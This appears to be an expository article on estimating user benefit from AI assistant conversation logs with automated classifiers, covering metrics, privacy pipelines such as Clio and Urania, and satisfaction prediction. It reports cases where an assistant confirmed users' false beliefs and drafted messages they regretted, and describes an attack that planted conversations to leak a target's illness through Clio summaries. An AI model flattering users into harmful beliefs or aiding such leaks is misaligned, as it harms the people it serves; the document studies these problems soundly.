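# Inferring user benefit from conversation logs with automated classifiers

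## What a conversation log can show about whether someone was helped

Companies that run AI assistants store users' conversations, and both the companies and outside researchers use these conversation logs to estimate whether the assistant helped. A log contains the text of the exchanges between a user and an assistant, with metadata such as the time and the model version. The logs are too numerous for any staff to read in full. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users were sending OpenAI's ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025.

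Analysts rely on classifiers, automatic procedures that assign a label or score to a message, a conversation or a user. Today the classifier is usually a large language model (LLM), the same kind of program as the assistant, given a written instruction to pick one answer from a short list. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran roughly 36 million such classifications over more than 3 million conversations. These classifiers score satisfaction, task success, change of mood, signs of dependence or distress, and learning. Analysts use all these scores to infer user benefit, meaning the respect in which a person is better off for having used the assistant. Much of the difficulty is that people can sound pleased without being better off.

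### What the log holds and what it leaves out

Besides the text, a log holds a few facts about the account. Chatterji and colleagues had the date each user first used ChatGPT, the country of registration, the subscription plan, and an age band five to seven years wide. Some logs also link one person's conversations over time, which let Phang and colleagues follow around 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months.

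Other logs don't link an exchange to earlier ones. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) analysed requests that business customers' software sends to its assistant Claude, and these arrive singly. Privacy limits can also prevent linking, as in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million Claude conversations, each in isolation.

Conversation logs mostly don't show what the user did next. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise answers, has a label for people who proceed without visible doubt, but some of them may have checked the answer elsewhere. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which tracks users of Bing Copilot and other chatbots over time, notes that its authors could not tell which interaction was a user's last. Someone who stops writing may have found what they needed, given up, or moved to a rival product, and these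 cases look the same in the data.

The log also omits most of the conversation's context. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that public logs do not capture what users already knew, what they wanted outside the chat, or what they had learned by a later date. Logs show users' feelings only as far as users type them. Chats that participants provide themselves can also be incomplete. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used logs from people who reported psychological harm, but these often omitted part of their history with chatbots, and the researchers had no clinical outcomes to compare them with.

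Better record-keeping could close some of these gaps, but no log can show what would have happened without the assistant. Anthropic had Claude estimate from transcripts whether users could have done the task alone. Claude judged that they could for 96% of requests about managing personal life and 82% of software requests. These are guesses based only on the text of the conversation. If they are even roughly right, the benefit of many successful conversations is time or effort saved on tasks that users would have done anyway. A firm causal claim needs a comparison with people who did not have the same help.

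### Four meanings of benefit

"Helped" can mean that the task got done, that the person felt better at the time, or that they were better off later, for example because the money arrived, the exam went well, or the quarrel ended. It can also mean reflective endorsement, which is the person's considered judgment, made later, that the interaction was good for them.

Published figures mostly concern task success and users' mood. Anthropic reports that 67% of conversations in its consumer app and 49% of business requests succeeded at their task, as judged by Claude from the transcripts. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that people who came for advice or comfort wrote slightly more positively at the end of a conversation than at the start. Anthropic notes that the study measured only the language people used in single conversations and cannot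 show a lasting emotional benefit.

In real conversations, a person can be helped in one of the four senses but not in another. Sharma and colleagues looked for cases in which an assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and then for signs that it had. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. The task was complete, but many then wrote back with regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

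A second group of about 50 people had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. They acted on these beliefs and harmed their finances, relationships and health, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Conversations with signs of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A person may therefore approve of an exchange that left them worse off, and may keep approving of it for as long as they hold the false belief. This is why later endorsement can't substitute for later outcomes, though it is the only one of the four in which the user's own values are the final standard.

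### Three kinds of evidence

Ratings are the most direct evidence of whether someone was helped. Most assistants show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beside each reply, but few people press them regularly. In the survey behind *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of these buttons, 23 of 526 respondents said they gave a rating every time they used ChatGPT. People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues warn that their rating data may over-represent problematic conversations.

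Evidence from users' behaviour and wording is far more plentiful. Users say thanks, complain, rephrase, follow a suggestion or leave. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' chats, includes both "ok thank you!" and "thats still wrong", and finds that open frustration is among the strongest predictors that a student will soon stop. Some complaints include information from outside the chat, as when one student objected that a friend had scored 84 out of 100 with a different answer. Thank-yous seldom do, since people usually write them before trying the answer.

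Researchers have turned such signals into written rules. *WildFeedback* (2024), which mines chats for training data, counts gratitude, praise, friendly jokes and compliance with the assistant's suggestions as signs of satisfaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' prompts, is more cautious and uses a "Cannot Judge" label for cases such as a user pasting in a new error message without comment.

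The last kind of evidence is a classifier's judgment from the transcript. It can cover conversations in which nobody pressed a button, and it can use the whole exchange, but it depends heavily on the user's wording. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a satisfaction classifier given the dialogue and the chatbot's reply reached about 75% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and on dissatisfied cases). When it was also given the user's next message, it reached about 95%. The gain was much smaller on data from ordinary users, who did not have to explain what was wrong with a bad reply.

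OpenAI's measure of interaction quality depends entirely on the user's next message. Chatterji and colleagues had a classifier check that message for satisfaction or dissatisfaction and answer Good, Bad or Unknown. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with the majority view of human readers was 0.14. The readers' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.20, so the problem may be that one message contains too little evidence. On whether a message was about work, the classifier's agreement with the majority was 0.83, and the readers' agreement with one another was 0.66.

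Scores that seem to confirm each other may rely on the same evidence. If a count of thank-yous and a classifier's satisfaction score rise together, both may have risen because users wrote "thank you" more often. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) describes its automatic judge as an approximation of what users would say, and as a screening layer to use alongside direct studies of users.

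### Terms for judging a measure

Six terms recur in discussions of how good such a measure is.

- A *proxy* is something observable that stands in for what one wants to know. Example: a closing thank-you as a proxy for satisfaction.
- *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. Example: a "learning" score that goes up whenever a user types "got it" has very little.
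- *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of true cases that a classifier flags. Example: the first-stage filter of Sharma and colleagues kept almost 90% of the conversations it was meant to catch.
- *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Example: if 1,000 users are not in distress and a distress classifier flags 20 of them, its specificity is 98%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are true cases. Example: in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a human coder confirmed 89% of the replies that the classifier had flagged as a user checking an answer. Nobody measured recall, so the number of missed cases is unknown.
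- The *base rate* is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. Example: Sharma and colleagues put severe potential for distorted beliefs at 0.076% of conversations, or 76 in every 100,000.

Precision depends on the other quantities:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose the true base rate is 0.076%, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens a million conversations. It flags 684 of the 760 true cases, but also 1% of the remaining 999,240 conversations, which makes 9,992 false alarms. Despite the classifier's low error rates, only about 6% of the flagged conversations are real cases. Analysts who know the error rates can correct the total, but they cannot tell which individual flags are right.

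Accuracy can be misleading when few users express satisfaction. The satisfaction classifier in WildFeedback was 91.7% accurate, with precision and recall both around 73%. If the precision and recall figures refer to satisfied cases, the three figures together imply that such cases made up about 15% of the data. A classifier that never detected satisfaction would then have been right about 85% of the time.

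Sensitivity, specificity and precision all compare a classifier's labels with more trusted labels, usually a human reader's. A classifier can match the trusted labels perfectly and still have poor construct validity if those labels don't measure what the researcher wants to know.

### The tenant's letter

In an invented conversation, a furious tenant tells the assistant that she moved out three weeks ago and her landlord has kept her whole deposit. She can't sleep, she needs the money for her next flat, and he won't answer the phone. The assistant replies with some sympathy and a firm letter saying that the landlord has missed a 14-day deadline to return the deposit, but the deadline where she lives is 30 days. She asks for a shorter letter, then for a line about small claims court, and finishes with "Perfect, thank you so much!"

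All the usual scores are good. Her last message contains praise and gratitude, so the satisfaction estimate is high. For sentiment, Anthropic's method places each message on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) and compares the first three with the last three. If her six messages score −1, −1, −0.5, 0, 0 and +1, the average moves from −0.83 to +0.33, a shift of +1.17 out of a possible 2. Task success also scores well because she wanted a letter, received one and accepted it. A classifier would need the local rule and her location to detect anything wrong.

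She sends the letter and files a claim the next day. The court dismisses the claim because the landlord's deadline has not passed, and she loses the filing fee. None of this appears in the log. If she returns to the assistant, she may start a new conversation that the analyst cannot connect to the old one.

She was satisfied, so the satisfaction estimate was correct, and a more accurate classifier would have given the same answer. The mistake is to report that score as a measure of whether she was helped. Whether the task succeeded depends on whether it was to draft a letter or to recover a deposit. She probably did feel better that evening. Whether she would later endorse the exchange depends on whether she traces the dismissal to the wrong date, and she might well blame the court instead. Without the conversation, she might have copied a template with the right deadline from a tenants'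 advice site, or done nothing and avoided the fee.

How often this happens is unknown, but Sharma and colleagues describe real cases in which users accepted ready-made messages with "perfect" and "I'll send this". In 0.018% of conversations, they found signs that a user had acted on the assistant's guidance against their own values. They consider this figure a likely lower bound because people who regret a message may never return to say so.

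### Choosing a meaning before choosing a signal

An analyst has to decide what "benefit" means in a study before writing the classifier's instructions, because the same words in a log can be good evidence of one kind of benefit and nearly useless as evidence of another.

| Meaning of benefit | Log signals that could bear on it | Evidence the log usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The task got done | The user's stated goal, corrections, reports that the answer worked, a check of the answer itself | Whether the result held up in use |
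| The person felt better at the time | Expressed sentiment, direct statements of relief | The feeling behind the words |
| The person was better off later | Return visits that report an outcome | Most outcomes, and the course of events without the assistant |
| The person endorses it on reflection | Later messages of regret or approval | The judgment of everyone who never came back |

When a log contains too little evidence for what they want to measure, researchers have sometimes narrowed their claims. Sharma and colleagues rate the *potential* for a user to act against their own values, because a transcript rarely reveals what those values are. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* treats its labels as signs of engagement in learning and does not claim that anyone retained the material. Phang and colleagues instead collected more evidence. They surveyed more than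 4,000 users and compared the answers with classifier labels of users' conversations, because self-reports may not match behaviour. They also ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days.

Researchers studying satisfaction could take the tenant's last message more or less at face value and ignore the deadline. If they are studying whether tenants recover their deposits, they should give that message almost no weight. The best evidence in the log would then be the date in the letter, checked against the law where she lives, and any later conversation in which she pastes in the landlord's reply.

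## Analysing conversations without exposing users

To check the date in the tenant's letter, an analyst would have to open her conversation, which may also contain her name, address and bank balance. Companies have therefore built systems in which a model analyses the conversations and staff see only its output. The systems differ in what information they keep, and that information limits which kinds of benefit an analyst can measure.

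### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio system, now called Anthropic Insights, turns a large sample of conversations into short descriptions of groups of similar ones. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024).

1. *Sampling.* Analysts draw a random sample from the consumer versions of Claude. They either pick conversations directly, or pick individual replies and keep the conversations that contain them.
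2. *Extraction.* A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Anthropic calls each answer a facet. The instructions limit the model to two sentences and tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. The tenant's conversation might become "The user asked for a letter demanding the return of a rental deposit."
3. *Clustering.* Software converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the neighbours into clusters, often thousands of them.
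4. *Minimum sizes.* Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Counting accounts matters because one person can write hundreds of similar conversations.
5. *Description.* A larger model reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence description. Its instructions also forbid private details.
6. *Audit.* Another prompted model scores each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that fail. A score of 3, for details that might narrow the field to a few thousand people, is a pass.

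Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. For a question with fixed answers, such as whether the user ended satisfied, Clio skips the clustering and counts the answers. Some of the privacy protection depends on policy. When Anthropic investigates abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

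### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Anthropic staff read 200 conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. The main errors came in long conversations on several topics, where the summary omitted some of the topics. The team also created 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. On a similar set of unethical or dangerous requests, its accuracy was 84%.

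These tests mostly concern topics, so they are less reassuring for anyone who wants to measure benefit. In 2026 three outside research groups designed studies to run on Clio, in a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). In its guidance for those groups, published in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that the original tests did not cover questions about users' emotional state or the assistant's behaviour. It also warns that Claude will answer a question even when the conversation contains almost no evidence, and will find a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one. Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option, and using fixed categories to measure how common something is, since two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

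Tamkin and colleagues had an auditing model score the text for privacy at successive stages. About 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries, and no cluster description scored below 4. (The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in its text and 25,000 in one of its tables.) The auditor correctly classified about 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, roughly half of which the researchers had seeded with invented private details. But the test can find only leaks that a model recognises. A detail the auditor rates as harmless might identify the tenant to her landlord. The test also used ordinary traffic, with no known attempts to defeat the safeguards.

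### An attack and an outside audit

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to defeat Clio's privacy protections. They built a local copy of Clio and mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make a published description reveal the target's illness. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker confidently named an illness for 17% of targets and was right every time. When it ran on Qwen models, for which nobody had tuned Clio's instructions, the attacker did so for 65% of targets and was nearly always right.

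Larger samples gave more protection. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded for 26% of targets in a sample of 1,000 conversations, but for only 2% in a sample of 100,000. The pilot studies used about 250,000 conversations each. But the attacker was still always right about that 2%, and a privacy promise has to cover those users as well as the average one. The researchers also found that a model used to audit for leaks missed major ones.

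Anthropic commissioned its own audit from a group at Imperial College London, which received the cluster descriptions from the pilot, two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit. The group could not identify any user, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially as a result.

The two teams disagree about planted conversations. Anthropic considers them impractical because an attacker would not know the study's questions or dates in advance, and the planted text would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know the design, and that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker. Kairouz also worked on Urania, a rival design discussed below. The audit found no leak in one release,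 and the attack showed that the design cannot guarantee against leaks, so the findings are compatible.

This attack works by getting an illness into a written description, so a study that publishes only counts is much less exposed to it. Counts can still reveal something when groups are small. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium. Even if the company withholds the figure for high frustration, a reader can work out that it is one conversation.

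### OpenAI's labels without text

In OpenAI's study of emotional use, Phang and colleagues labelled conversations with 25 automated classifiers instead of generating written descriptions. Each classifier output yes, no or unsure for a question such as whether the user's language suggested loneliness. No human read the conversations, and the researchers kept the labels but not the text.

OpenAI attached these labels to internal user identifiers, so the researchers could calculate the share of each person's conversations that triggered a classifier, follow it over time and compare it with that person's survey answers. One group consisted of the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on any given day, and anyone who entered it stayed in it for the rest of the study. The comparison group was a random sample of people who used the same mode. Anthropic's pilot could not have followed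 individuals over time, because each study drew a fresh random sample and released only group totals.

Tracking individual users over time creates a different privacy risk. A table showing that one user's conversations suggested loneliness week after week is a psychological record, even if it contains no conversation text. The risk depends on who can open the table and whether they can link the account identifier to a name.

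Labels alone are also hard to check. Phang and colleagues validated each classifier on a small set of internal examples, but a "no" caused by a badly worded question looks the same as a correct "no". Written descriptions sometimes reveal such errors. When a University of Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude, Anthropic removed one question from the results because staff strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading descriptions.

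### Urania and differential privacy

Clio and OpenAI's pipeline both depend on models following instructions and staff following rules. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a Google project, offer a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. A procedure is differentially private if its published output would be almost equally likely whether or not any one conversation was in the data. Readers of the output can therefore learn very little about that conversation in particular. Formally, let M be the procedure, x and x′ two datasets that differ by one conversation, and E any set of possible outputs:

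Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, including the tenant's conversation makes any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise and limiting what each conversation can contribute. It computes noisy cluster centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation. If the list has no keyword for a topic, such as rental deposits, the descriptions will not mention it.

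Urania's privacy protection removed much of the detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public dataset and measured the share of topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio that Urania also found. That share was 0.91 with no privacy protection, 0.72 at the loosest private setting and 0.08 at the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. The researchers could not tell which topics had disappeared. A model comparing the two systems' descriptions chose Urania's in 62–70% of cases, but its separate ratings averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 for both systems, so that result means little.

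Even the strictest setting gave a fairly loose privacy guarantee. The ε values for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts add up to 4, which allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 55. This total excludes the ε used to build the keyword list. The factor is a worst-case limit, and actual leakage may be far smaller. The guarantee also applies only to single conversations, so someone who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations gets much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work.

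Differential privacy barely affects the accuracy of simple totals. At ε = 1, Urania's counting method typically changes a count by one or two, which is negligible if 60,000 of 100,000 conversations ended well. The change matters more when analysts divide the data by topic, language and model version until some groups contain only a handful of conversations. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several differentially private methods, notes that earlier work mostly publishes each attribute separately. Separate totals for topic and satisfaction would not show whether the dissatisfied users were the ones with legal questions.

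### What the privacy choices do to the results

Analysing each conversation separately hides patterns that develop across conversations. If a student asks for the same explanation in five conversations and thanks the assistant each time, the classifier records five successes. Someone who turns to the assistant every night may never write anything unusual in any one conversation.

Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English, which changes the mix of both people and topics. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about care for elderly people. A satisfaction rate for English speakers may not hold for users with different needs, even if the classifier works equally well in every language.

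Text-only analysis leaves out evidence that the user and the assistant both had. OpenAI's classifiers read transcripts of the voice conversations, so they could not detect a flat or tearful tone in "I'm fine". Google has used Urania to study image generation. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes users' images as among the most private things they upload, and presents Urania as a method for analysing text prompts. A classifier that processes only the prompt can detect that someone wanted a family photo repaired but cannot assess whether the repair looked right. If a tenant uploads her lease and asks whether the assistant's letter fits it, a classifier without access to the lease cannot assess whether it does.

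Human checks usually have to rely on conversations that people have agreed to share. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations gathered by offering free access to OpenAI's models. WildChat is skewed towards casual and creative use, with many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data, and Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations.

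Using opted-in customers of the same product avoids that mismatch but may introduce another. Anthropic sampled coding conversations for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, only from consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The appendix does not compare these consumers with other users. People who opt in may trust the company more, pay less attention to settings or have less to hide. Someone writing about a divorce or an illness has more reason to refuse, so an opted-in sample could underrepresent the conversations on which a distress classifier most needs checking.

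Suppose a distress classifier has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 2% of opted-in conversations involve distress, about 25% of its flags will be correct. If 10% of other conversations involve distress, about 64% of its flags will be correct in that group. Sensitivity may also differ between the groups if people who opt in write more openly about their feelings. Analysts can look for differences between the groups without reading private text by comparing conversation lengths, languages, topics and classifier labels. Similar results in both groups would be reassuring, but they couldn't rule out differences in how people express themselves.

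### Sampling decisions to write down before scoring

Analysts who choose the sample after seeing the scores can pick the one that looks best, even without meaning to. They should therefore write down four decisions before they see the scores.

The unit of analysis can be a message, a conversation or a user. Suppose nine people each have one satisfied conversation of four messages, and a tenth has eleven unsatisfied conversations of 20 messages each. Dissatisfaction is then 10% by user, 55% by conversation and 86% by message. Sampling replies, as Anthropic sometimes does, over-represents long conversations. It also gives Clio the transcript only up to the sampled reply, so a closing "thank you" or complaint may be missing. These endings matter for measuring satisfaction, though their absence hardly affects a study of topics.

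Analysts also need a rule for turning message labels into conversation labels. If one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, long conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. With a 2% false-alarm rate per message and independent errors, a five-message conversation has a 10% chance of a false flag and a 50-message one has a 64% chance.

Analysts should have a reason for the time window they choose. Anthropic's first figures on general use came from eight days in October 2024, when many students were in term. For METR, Anthropic chose a window that spanned a model release so that the researchers could compare usage before and after. An analyst who wants one satisfaction rate for one assistant should avoid a window that spans a release. The plan should specify how to treat conversations that are still going when the window closes.

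The analysis can exclude account types, languages, and anything the privacy rules later remove. Anthropic's pilot left out business customers, so it cannot show how well Claude serves them. After the automatic steps, staff removed or redacted clusters covering 3–4% of conversations in each study. Minimum cluster sizes also remove rare uses, even if the people involved gained or lost a lot.

The minimum conversation length depends on the measure. Anthropic's comparison of mood in the first three and last three messages requires at least six messages so that the two groups don't overlap. A minimum like this excludes conversations where people got their answer immediately, as well as those where they gave up after one bad reply, so analysts should record how many conversations it removes.

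## Estimating satisfaction and task success from a transcript

After choosing a sample, analysts need a way to score each transcript. The two most common scores are for user satisfaction and task success. Researchers studied both long before large language models, and they already knew that a system could do better on one and worse on the other.

### PARADISE

In the 1990s, telephone systems answered spoken questions about train times. One system asked callers to confirm each detail it had heard, while another assumed it had heard correctly and moved on. The cautious system completed more requests, but its dialogues took about twice as long, and the researchers who compared the two could not tell which difference mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed letting users' ratings decide:

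Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) measures task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of attempts to repair a misunderstanding. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Users rate their satisfaction after each dialogue, and a linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict those ratings.

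To measure success, the researchers give each user a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, and keep a key with the correct details. They then compare the key with the details that the user and the system actually exchanged:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that match the key, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data in which two systems match the key on 79.5% and 59% of details. The chance rate is 7.9%, so κ is 0.78 for the first system and 0.56 for the second. Misunderstandings that the system corrects before the dialogue ends do not lower κ, but the extra utterances count as costs.

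The weights come from satisfaction ratings, so mistakes that callers don't notice count for little. If many callers hang up satisfied after getting the wrong departure time, κ falls while their ratings stay high, and the regression gives task success a smaller weight.

This method needs an answer key and user ratings. Live conversation logs have no key because no researcher set the task, and few users leave a rating. Later methods try to estimate task success or satisfaction from the text.

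### Learning a rubric from rated conversations

PARADISE requires researchers to list the possible costs in advance. In SPUR (2024), Lin, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft instead had a language model read conversations that users had rated and write down why each user seemed satisfied or dissatisfied. The model then condensed those reasons into a short rubric and used it to score new conversations, a process that *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) describes as iterative prompting. Analysts can read the rubric and remove a bad criterion, which they can't easily do with a classifier that outputs only a number.

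The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* tests a reimplementation of this approach on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. For the data, 115 Chinese speakers planned meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with an assistant, then rated each reply from 1 to 5. The test counted a rating of 3 or lower as dissatisfied and measured how well each method found those replies using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

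The SPUR-style method scored 0.30, the best result among the judges given no information about the individual user. But the rubric added very little, because about 16% of all the rated replies scored 3 or lower, so a classifier that flagged every reply as dissatisfying would score about 0.27. The original SPUR may do better with a stronger model and with rated conversations from the product it was built for.

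The benchmark's own evaluator scored 0.37 by using each person's earlier ratings. It infers from a user's other tasks what separated a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for that person. It then adjusts its scores to match how generously the person usually rates. In a smaller test with 20 users, the same language model scored 0.05 without this information, so it missed nearly all the dissatisfied replies. A company can use this method only if it links a person's conversations over time and that person has rated some of them.

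### Asking finer questions

Another approach replaces the single question about satisfaction with several narrower ones. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) uses eight questions on qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, plus a ninth on overall satisfaction. Most questions are answered on a scale from 1 to 4, and a language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. A small neural network trained on human ratings then uses all these probabilities to predict the satisfaction score that a particular person would give.

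The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of artificial conversations. They tested it on 223 real conversations, in which 13 professional annotators asked for help with Microsoft's Azure cloud service and rated their own conversations. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical prediction error that gives large errors more weight.

| Method | Error on the 1–4 satisfaction scale |
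|---|---|
| Guess the average training score every time | 0.82 |
| Ask the model for overall satisfaction and take its likeliest answer | 1.19 |
| Ask the same question and average the answers by probability | 0.90 |
| Ask the same question and calibrate to each annotator | 0.78 |
| Ask all nine questions and calibrate to each annotator | 0.42 |

Asking the model directly gave less accurate estimates than guessing the average for every conversation. Calibrating that one answer barely helped, but adding the finer questions cut the error to about half that of guessing the average.

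The finer questions covered much of what the annotators cared about. When the network received the annotators' answers to the eight questions, its predictions correlated with their satisfaction at 0.72, compared with 0.35 when it had only the model's answers. The model was particularly bad at judging redundancy, conciseness and efficiency, where its direct answers barely correlated with the annotators'.

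The improvement may still be smaller than it looks. On the artificial conversations, the error fell from 0.82 to 0.40, and Hashemi and colleagues interpret a reduction of this size as explaining about three-quarters of the variation in ratings. Predictions that good should correlate with the ratings at 0.87 or higher, but the reported correlation is 0.40. The error and the correlation could both be right if the correlation was calculated separately for each annotator and then averaged. In that case, much of the gain would come from learning that some annotators rate more generously than others.

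Results without the annotator-specific part of the network fit that explanation. On the real conversations, removing that part raised the error from 0.42 to 0.60 and lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.20. Companies mostly score users who have never rated anything, so these weaker results are more relevant to them.

### Predicting ratings of coding agents

That test used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, but stronger models also failed on the direct question with coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands as well as chat. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied more than 36,000 sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The interface asked users for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent finished a stretch of work. Users rated about 5% of sessions, or 1,747 in total.

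They tried two ways of predicting the ratings. In one, a language model (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4) read the whole session and gave a score. In the other, they trained conventional statistical models on 15 features of each session, such as the user's sentiment, the number of messages, the agent's mistakes and whether the agent had pushed code to a shared repository.

The feature-based models were more accurate, with mean squared errors of around 1.4, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 for the language models, which tended to predict lower ratings than users gave. The published figures imply that always guessing the average rating would have given an error of at most about 1.5, so the language models again did worse than a constant guess.

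The three studies used different users, tasks and rating scales, but their correlations between predicted and actual ratings are similar.

| Study | Language model asked directly | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* | 0.19 | 0.36, using the user's past ratings |
| Hashemi and colleagues | 0.11–0.14 | 0.35, using finer questions and calibration |
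| Chen and colleagues | 0.14–0.23 | 0.29, using 15 features of the session |

A correlation of 0.36 means that the predictions account for about 13% of the variation in ratings, so a single prediction is weak evidence of whether that person was satisfied. An average over thousands of conversations can still be useful if the errors are similar in the groups being compared. Chen and colleagues correct their averages with a sample of real ratings.

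### OpenAI's next-message classifier

OpenAI's interaction-quality classifier looks for the user's reaction in their next message, rather than predicting a rating, and labels that message Good, Bad or Unknown. By mid-2025, Good messages were more than four times as common as Bad ones, according to eDiscovery Today's summary of the study, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was highest for conversations about self-expression, at 7 to 1, and lowest for multimedia and technical help.

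These differences between topics may not reflect the quality of the answers. When code fails, the user gets an error message and has a reason to come back and complain. Someone chatting about their day gets no such signal and may reply warmly out of habit. The classifier could label every message correctly and still make technical help look worse than it is.

The ratio also leaves out everyone who did not react. Suppose 20 of 100 users write a Good message, 5 write a Bad one and 75 write neither. The ratio is 4 to 1, which would put satisfaction at 80%. But the true figure could be anywhere from 20%, if the other 75 were all dissatisfied, to 95%, if they were all satisfied.

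To check the classifier, Chatterji and colleagues compared its labels with those of human readers on 149 conversations from WildChat, where, as noted earlier, the readers seldom agreed with one another. They also compared its labels with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The second check is better in one respect, because the ratings come from the users themselves and nobody has to guess what a stranger felt. But it covers only people who press the buttons. If those people are also more outspoken in their messages, the classifier will look more accurate than it is for everyone else.

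### Task success and time saved

Anthropic's Economic Index report gives success rates of 67% for consumer conversations and 49% for business requests. These rates come from asking Claude whether the task succeeded, rather than how the user reacted. Claude can therefore judge a conversation in which the user never reacts, and it can mark an answer as wrong even if the user was delighted with it.

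The consumer and business rates are hard to compare. A consumer conversation can recover from a bad first answer, and the user's later messages often show whether it did. A business request is a single exchange, so Claude has to judge the reply without seeing any reaction to it. This difference in evidence may explain some of the gap between the rates, as may the kinds of task that businesses send.

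A model that judges its own answers may also repeat its mistakes. If Claude had written the tenant's letter and had the deadline wrong, it would probably make the same error when judging the letter. A different company's model would help as the judge only where the two models make different mistakes. A human reader who doesn't know the deadline would also pass the letter, so a useful validation needs tasks whose outcome someone has established independently.

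Anthropic also uses Claude to estimate from transcripts how much time users saved. Any estimate of this kind is a subtraction:

time saved = time the task would take without the assistant − time it took with the assistant

Timestamps show how long the conversation lasted, but not how long the user spent checking the answer or using it. The log also doesn't show how long the task would have taken without the assistant, so the model has to estimate that from the task description, usually without information about the user's skill. If the user could not have done the task alone, "time saved" has no clear meaning, because the alternative might have been to pay an expert or give up.

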